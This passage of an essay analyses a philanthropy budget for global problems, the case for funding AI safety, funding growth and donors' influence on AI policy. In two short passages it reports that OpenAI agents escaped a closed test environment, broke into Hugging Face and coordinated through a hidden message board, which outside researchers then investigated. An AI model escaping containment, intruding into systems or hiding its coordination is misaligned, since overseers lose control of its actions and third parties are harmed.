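Another worry is that rich people hold much of their wealth in shares, companies and property. If they all sold some of it at once to pay, prices would fall and the 2.5% would raise less. This problem is limited because the extra $3.5 trillion is about 1.5% of what the wealthiest 1% own, and many of them could pay out of income. Donors could also give shares directly, and the long programmes could keep them as investments until they needed the cash, though houses and private firms are harder to give away in parts.

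Politics is a more serious obstacle. Donors can pay for a water system, but somebody has to maintain it, set the charges and stop officials from stealing the money. The maternal care line assumes that women want the services and that there are enough trained staff. Only governments can take nuclear weapons off high alert. TED advertised the talk by asking whether the answer might be "throwing money at the problems", according to a description reprinted by Video Highlight. Cargill and her co-authors are more careful in the report, writing that funding alone will not be enough and that even cash transfers need working payment systems and the cooperation of local governments.

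The plan also assumes that everyone in the 1% takes part voluntarily. That is not realistic, but the work on catastrophic risks could be funded without full participation. A tenth of the extra money, $350 billion, would cover the pandemic, nuclear and AI budgets in full, even at the report's higher prices. The same amount would cover less than a third of the water budget.

### What the exercise was for

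Cargill responds to such objections that she never meant the budget as a plan to carry out. In the report, she and her co-authors say they are confident the budget is not the best way to spend $3.5 trillion. They chose projects that could absorb huge sums, and they tell individual donors that better options exist for smaller gifts. They say they want to show what ambitious giving could achieve and make people more optimistic about it. They also want to normalize pledges like those of Bill Gates and Warren Buffett, who have promised to give away nearly all their wealth.

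This is a fair defence against complaints about the details. If people believe that ending extreme poverty for a year would cost more than the world could ever afford, it is useful for them to hear a figure of $260 billion, even if the true figure is $400 billion. The defence is weaker on the revenue side, because an audience that remembers "10%" will underestimate how much the wealthy would give under the plan, and much of the point was to change what people think the rich should give.

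The budget is also not enough to decide where a donor should give next, because it shows the cost of solving whole problems. A donor with $10 million needs to know what the next $10 million would do. In the report's own example, malaria nets and medicine save a life for roughly $5,000, even if nobody funds eradication.

After the talk, Cargill took questions from Anna Verghese, who runs The Audacious Project, TED's programme that funds large charitable projects. According to TwinMind, Cargill accepted that not everyone on $60,000 can afford to give 10%. She thought people would give more if they knew how unequal the world is and had better information about where to give. She recommended GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, and GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. Both are sensible choices for a general audience because their results are much easier to measure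 than the results of work on nuclear or AI risk.

The panel that responded to the talk covered strategies for ambitious giving, past successes, the management of risk and advice for new donors.

If the purpose was to change attitudes, the number of people who pledged would be one measure of success. Longview Philanthropy's pledge page doesn't give that number.

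## What the very wealthy should do about AI risk

The smallest item in Cargill's 2023 budget, $1 billion for AI safety, rests on a short argument in the fact sheet. Longview Philanthropy reasons as follows:

1. AI is improving quickly and may well come to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
2. Even the people who build these systems know little about how they work before releasing them.
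3. Surveyed researchers gave a 14% chance that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".
4. Safety research gets under $100 million a year, against about $100 billion a year invested in AI.
5. For $1 billion, donors could therefore multiply safety funding by ten.

Events since 2023 have mostly supported the first two steps. The fact sheet cites a forecast of a 50% chance of such machines by 2059. According to *2022 AI expert survey results*, that forecast left out a similar question about automating all jobs, which had produced much later dates when it was asked in 2016. By 2026, though, some effective altruists were debating what donors should do before the end of 2029, because they thought AI might soon drive its own development.

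On the second step, poor understanding of a product makes danger harder to rule out, but it doesn't make the product dangerous. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes how the agents coordinated through a hidden message board. The break-in is evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, though it was far less serious than extinction.

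### The 14% and the aeroplane

The 14% is a mean. The survey came from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* gives these average probabilities:

| Long-run effect of human-level AI | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely bad | 14% |
| Fairly bad | 17% |
| Roughly neutral | 18% |
| Fairly good | 26% |
| Extremely good | 24% |

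The median for "extremely bad" was only 5%. A few very high answers can pull the mean well above the median. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, for example, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. The actual answers were less lopsided than in this example, since nearly half the respondents gave 10% or more. IFLScience reported that 38% did so in a follow-up survey.

Longview Philanthropy attributes the 14% to "the people building these systems". But the respondents to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) were researchers who had recently published at two big machine learning conferences, a much wider group than the staff of the leading AI companies. The question also covered extremely bad outcomes in general, with extinction as an example.

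The fact sheet adds that no one would get on an aeroplane with even a 1% chance of crashing. The mean and median are both well above 1%, so the comparison works with either, but it has weaknesses. Airlines know their crash rates from millions of flights, whereas the survey collected opinions about something that has never happened. A passenger can also stay at home and lose little, while a world without advanced AI would lose whatever good it might do. Someone with a fatal illness may sensibly accept an operation that has a 5% chance of killing them. Whether AI is more like the flight or the operation depends on how badly we need it soon.

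The comparison is too mild in one way, because passengers choose to fly, while an AI catastrophe would also kill people who never agreed to the risk. The comparison also supports a stronger conclusion than Longview's, since an airline that found a 14% chance of a crash would ground the plane before paying for more research. A donor who finds the comparison convincing should at least consider funding work on how to slow AI down. The fact sheet mentions preventing races between AI companies, but its $1 billion is for safety research.

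Cargill returned to the subject in her May 2024 talk. The announcement, IAI's *Solo Talk*, starts from the claim that humanity is on track to build AI it can't understand or control, with extinction as the default outcome. It also lists "what the pessimists missed entirely" as a topic, but doesn't include her answers.

### What Cargill thinks philanthropy is for

On *The TED Interview* later that month, Cargill called philanthropy an "insanely valuable type of capital" because it can do things that markets won't. She wanted givers to focus on the beneficiaries and the best thing they can do for the world, rather than on themselves. Philanthropy, she said, "shouldn't be a vehicle to distract from your terrible business practices". She also thought that work on pandemics and AI helps people today while keeping options open for future generations.

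Customers pay for some AI safety because they want reliable products, but they have much less reason to pay for outside scrutiny of AI companies. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in two outside groups, the nonprofit Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI systems. According to TNW, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. Berger has an interest in saying so, but it is hard to think of a customer who would have funded Redwood's early years. An AI company could have, but Redwood would then have been less independent.

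Cargill's remark about business practices will matter more as AI companies make their staff rich. An employee who gives to AI safety may be paying to reduce a risk that their employer creates. The gift can still do a lot of good, but by Cargill's standard it shouldn't distract anyone from asking whether the company's products are safe.

### Is AI safety still neglected?

AI safety funding has grown a great deal since 2023. Open Philanthropy gave about $50 million of the "less than $100 million" listed in the fact sheet. Now called Coefficient Giving, it gave about $400 million in 2025, four times the fact sheet's upper limit for the whole field. If it gives the same in 2026 and the $350 million estimate for Longview is right, the two will give $750 million. Some of Longview's money goes to other causes, but smaller AI safety funders would add to the total, so the field may be close to the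 $1 billion that Cargill asked for. Coefficient expects to give $2 billion across all causes in 2026, but about half of that is a one-off increase for global health charities, according to TNW.

To see what this does to the value of another gift, suppose that the benefit of safety work grows with the logarithm of its yearly funding *F*:

benefit = *k* × ln *F*, so an extra dollar adds *k*/*F*

Here *k* stands for how much good a given percentage increase in funding does. An extra dollar does a quarter as much good when funding is $400 million as it did at $100 million, and a tenth as much at $1 billion. Raising funding from $1 billion to $10 billion would do only as much good as raising it from $100 million to $1 billion did. The three-test formula gives the same result if scale and solvability stay fixed.

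They may not have stayed fixed. Researchers can now study systems that misbehave, where they once had to guess about future ones, which could make each dollar more useful. Companies are also spending far more on AI than in 2022, which may leave less time. But *k* would have to be ten times larger to cancel a tenfold rise in funding. If *k* hasn't changed, the cost per life saved also rises tenfold. The estimate of £1 per life in Cargill's book would become £10, still far cheaper than the best short-term charities, while the more sceptical estimate of £2,000 would become £20,000, far more expensive than those charities.

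Much more money may become available. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion for philanthropy if both companies went public as planned. Ransohoff assumed they would give away 10% a year. In Asterisk's debate *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger thought this rate possible but very uncertain. The Stanford political theorist Rob Reich replied that even the wealthy have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year.

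| Share given away each year | Total ($ billion) | If a tenth goes to AI safety ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7 | 0.37 |
| 1.5% | 5.6 | 0.56 |
| 5%, the minimum for US private foundations | 18.5 | 1.85 |
| 10%, Ransohoff's assumption | 37 | 3.7 |

The one-tenth share for AI safety is only an illustration, but the lowest row nearly matches what Coefficient gave the field in 2025. In the highest row, an extra dollar would do less than 3% of what it did at $100 million. The lowest rates may be too pessimistic for this money, because much of it is already committed to charity. Cargill proposes that the rich give 2.5% of their net worth each year, which is roughly twice what they usually give, by Reich's figures.

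Committed money can also sit unspent. Reich worries most about donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on. Berger replied that they pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich accepted 15 to 20% but pointed out that the industry doesn't report on each fund separately, so the average could include many that pay out nothing.

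TNW raises a different problem, which is that the budget for checking AI companies will increasingly depend on their share prices and will fall if the shares do. A fall might also mean that AI was progressing more slowly, which would make the work less urgent, but it would be worse if prices fell while the technology kept improving.

### Spend now or save?

Some donors with AI shares may do more good by waiting to give. William MacAskill, who co-wrote the case for strong longtermism, and Tom Davidson argue for this in the Forethought podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly builds better AI. They think donors who expect one could see their investments grow 10 to 100 times, because markets haven't priced it in. During the explosion, donors could also pay for AI systems to research neglected problems,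 such as defence against pandemics, instead of competing for a few human experts. MacAskill and Davidson consider this argument much weaker for small donors.

In a draft, MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, thinks it should be 30 to 50%. For a donor with a $100 million budget, that would mean giving $30 to $50 million instead of $5 million, which still leaves at least half for later.

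Carol N mainly argues that other donors will get richer too. Suppose you can give $1 billion this year and supply half of the funding. If you wait for your money to grow tenfold, the $100 billion a year that others are expected to give will also have grown tenfold, because it is held in the same shares. Your $10 billion will then be about 1% of the total. By the logarithmic rule, giving now adds 0.69*k* and giving later adds 0.01*k*, so waiting is better only if *k* grows about seventyfold. This assumes that all the new money goes to the same cause. If only a tenth of it does, *k* needs to grow about sevenfold, which is easier to believe if AI researchers become cheap and plentiful.

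Organisations also take years to find useful work and earn trust. Redwood could help investigate the Hugging Face break-in because donors had funded the organisation long before. MacAskill and Davidson accept part of this argument. They worry that learning to give well may depend on experience that AI thinking can't speed up, and MacAskill agrees that the best use of money now may be whatever makes later giving more effective.

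A commenter on Carol N's post quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks later money will matter little because by then we will either be dead or have lost, or we will be winning and have plenty of funding. Carol N replies that MacAskill has a different goal. He thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary so much in value that aiming for the best of them matters more than survival. Saving makes more sense on that view. A donor who mainly wants to prevent extinction has better reason to give now. Berger likewise advises donors with ready money to spend faster, before newcomers fill the best funding gaps.

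Cargill's 2023 and 2024 statements predate this exchange and don't commit her to either side.

### Donors' power over AI policy

Whether they spend now or later, a few donors and their advisers will have influence over AI policy that nobody voted to give them. Reich argues in the Asterisk debate that large-scale philanthropy turns private wealth into public influence, a form of power that citizens of a democracy should examine rather than feel grateful for. Reich's example is Bill Gates, who watched a documentary about a foreign school curriculum while on a treadmill and decided to try it in American schools. Reich also has ideas about education while exercising, but can't pay to put them into practice. The tax system subsidises donors like Gates and requires little of them in return.

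Reich thinks the danger grows when donors try to change public policy, as many AI safety donors do. Berger told Smith that regulators might later hire the experts whom philanthropy now supports. Hiring them could give governments knowledge they lack, but funding them also gives donors a say in who becomes an expert. The debate between Berger and Reich was itself linked to a big donor, since Asterisk disclosed that it receives money from Coefficient Giving.

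Political opponents have made cruder versions of the complaint. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) names Coefficient and Longview as groups "about to become very powerful, very quickly", and accuses effective altruism of asking Americans to care less about America. Forlini reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to "strong arm" the military, and that a Pentagon under secretary called its ideology "dangerous". Nolan writes in *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing* (2026) that the administration and its allies are stoking a culture war over AI.

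These attacks show that donors' money can make AI safety an easier political target. They are weak arguments about accountability, because the administration mainly wants to prevent regulation. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Donors who worry about this are therefore not imposing an eccentric fear on the public, though people who share the worry may still disagree with the policies donors support.

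Berger replies to Reich that some people have no political voice. The children who would benefit from a malaria vaccine can't vote in American elections and have too little money to interest drug companies. Cargill made the same point about future generations in her 2021 chapter. This is a good reason for somebody to fund work on their behalf, but it leaves open why that person should be a billionaire and how anyone could correct the billionaire's mistakes.

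Reich would let philanthropists pay for long, risky experiments and then ask elected governments to adopt the ones that work. For example, a donor could pay for new ways to test AI models and leave legislators to decide whether to require them. Reich also recommends that donors without expert staff give through organisations such as Coefficient. This would probably improve their choices, but it would also leave the decisions to fewer people.

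The Future Fund shows what can go wrong when so much depends on one donor. Its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023. The fund opened in late February 2022 (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*). It gave Longview $15 million, according to the older EA Forum entry, which cites the fund's own list of grants. That was thirty times what Open Philanthropy had given by July 2022. Longview accepted the money before FTX collapsed and the fraud became public, so the grant is not evidence that Longview knew about it. Cargill warned about bad business practices eighteen months after the collapse, but her warning covers only donors. An adviser such as Longview also needs rules about whose money to accept, and a way to survive losing it.

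Cargill's best answer to the worry about power also comes from *The TED Interview*, where she said that "we don't get to be the tyrants" who decide how the future should go or recklessly endanger it. This limits what donors should try to do. Preventing a pandemic or an AI catastrophe leaves later generations free to choose almost any kind of society, whereas using AI to spread one donor's values would not. Her remark also counts against people who would risk everyone's future by building dangerous AI.

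But the remark concerns our power over future people, while Reich is worried about donors' power over people alive now. A rule that restricts who may build advanced AI could preserve future people's options and still make some companies richer, delay useful medicines or give one government an advantage. People will disagree about whether such a rule is worth those effects, and good intentions don't entitle a donor to settle the question. It would help if Longview published the best case against each grant it recommends, which it already writes down, so that people outside the donor's circle could object.
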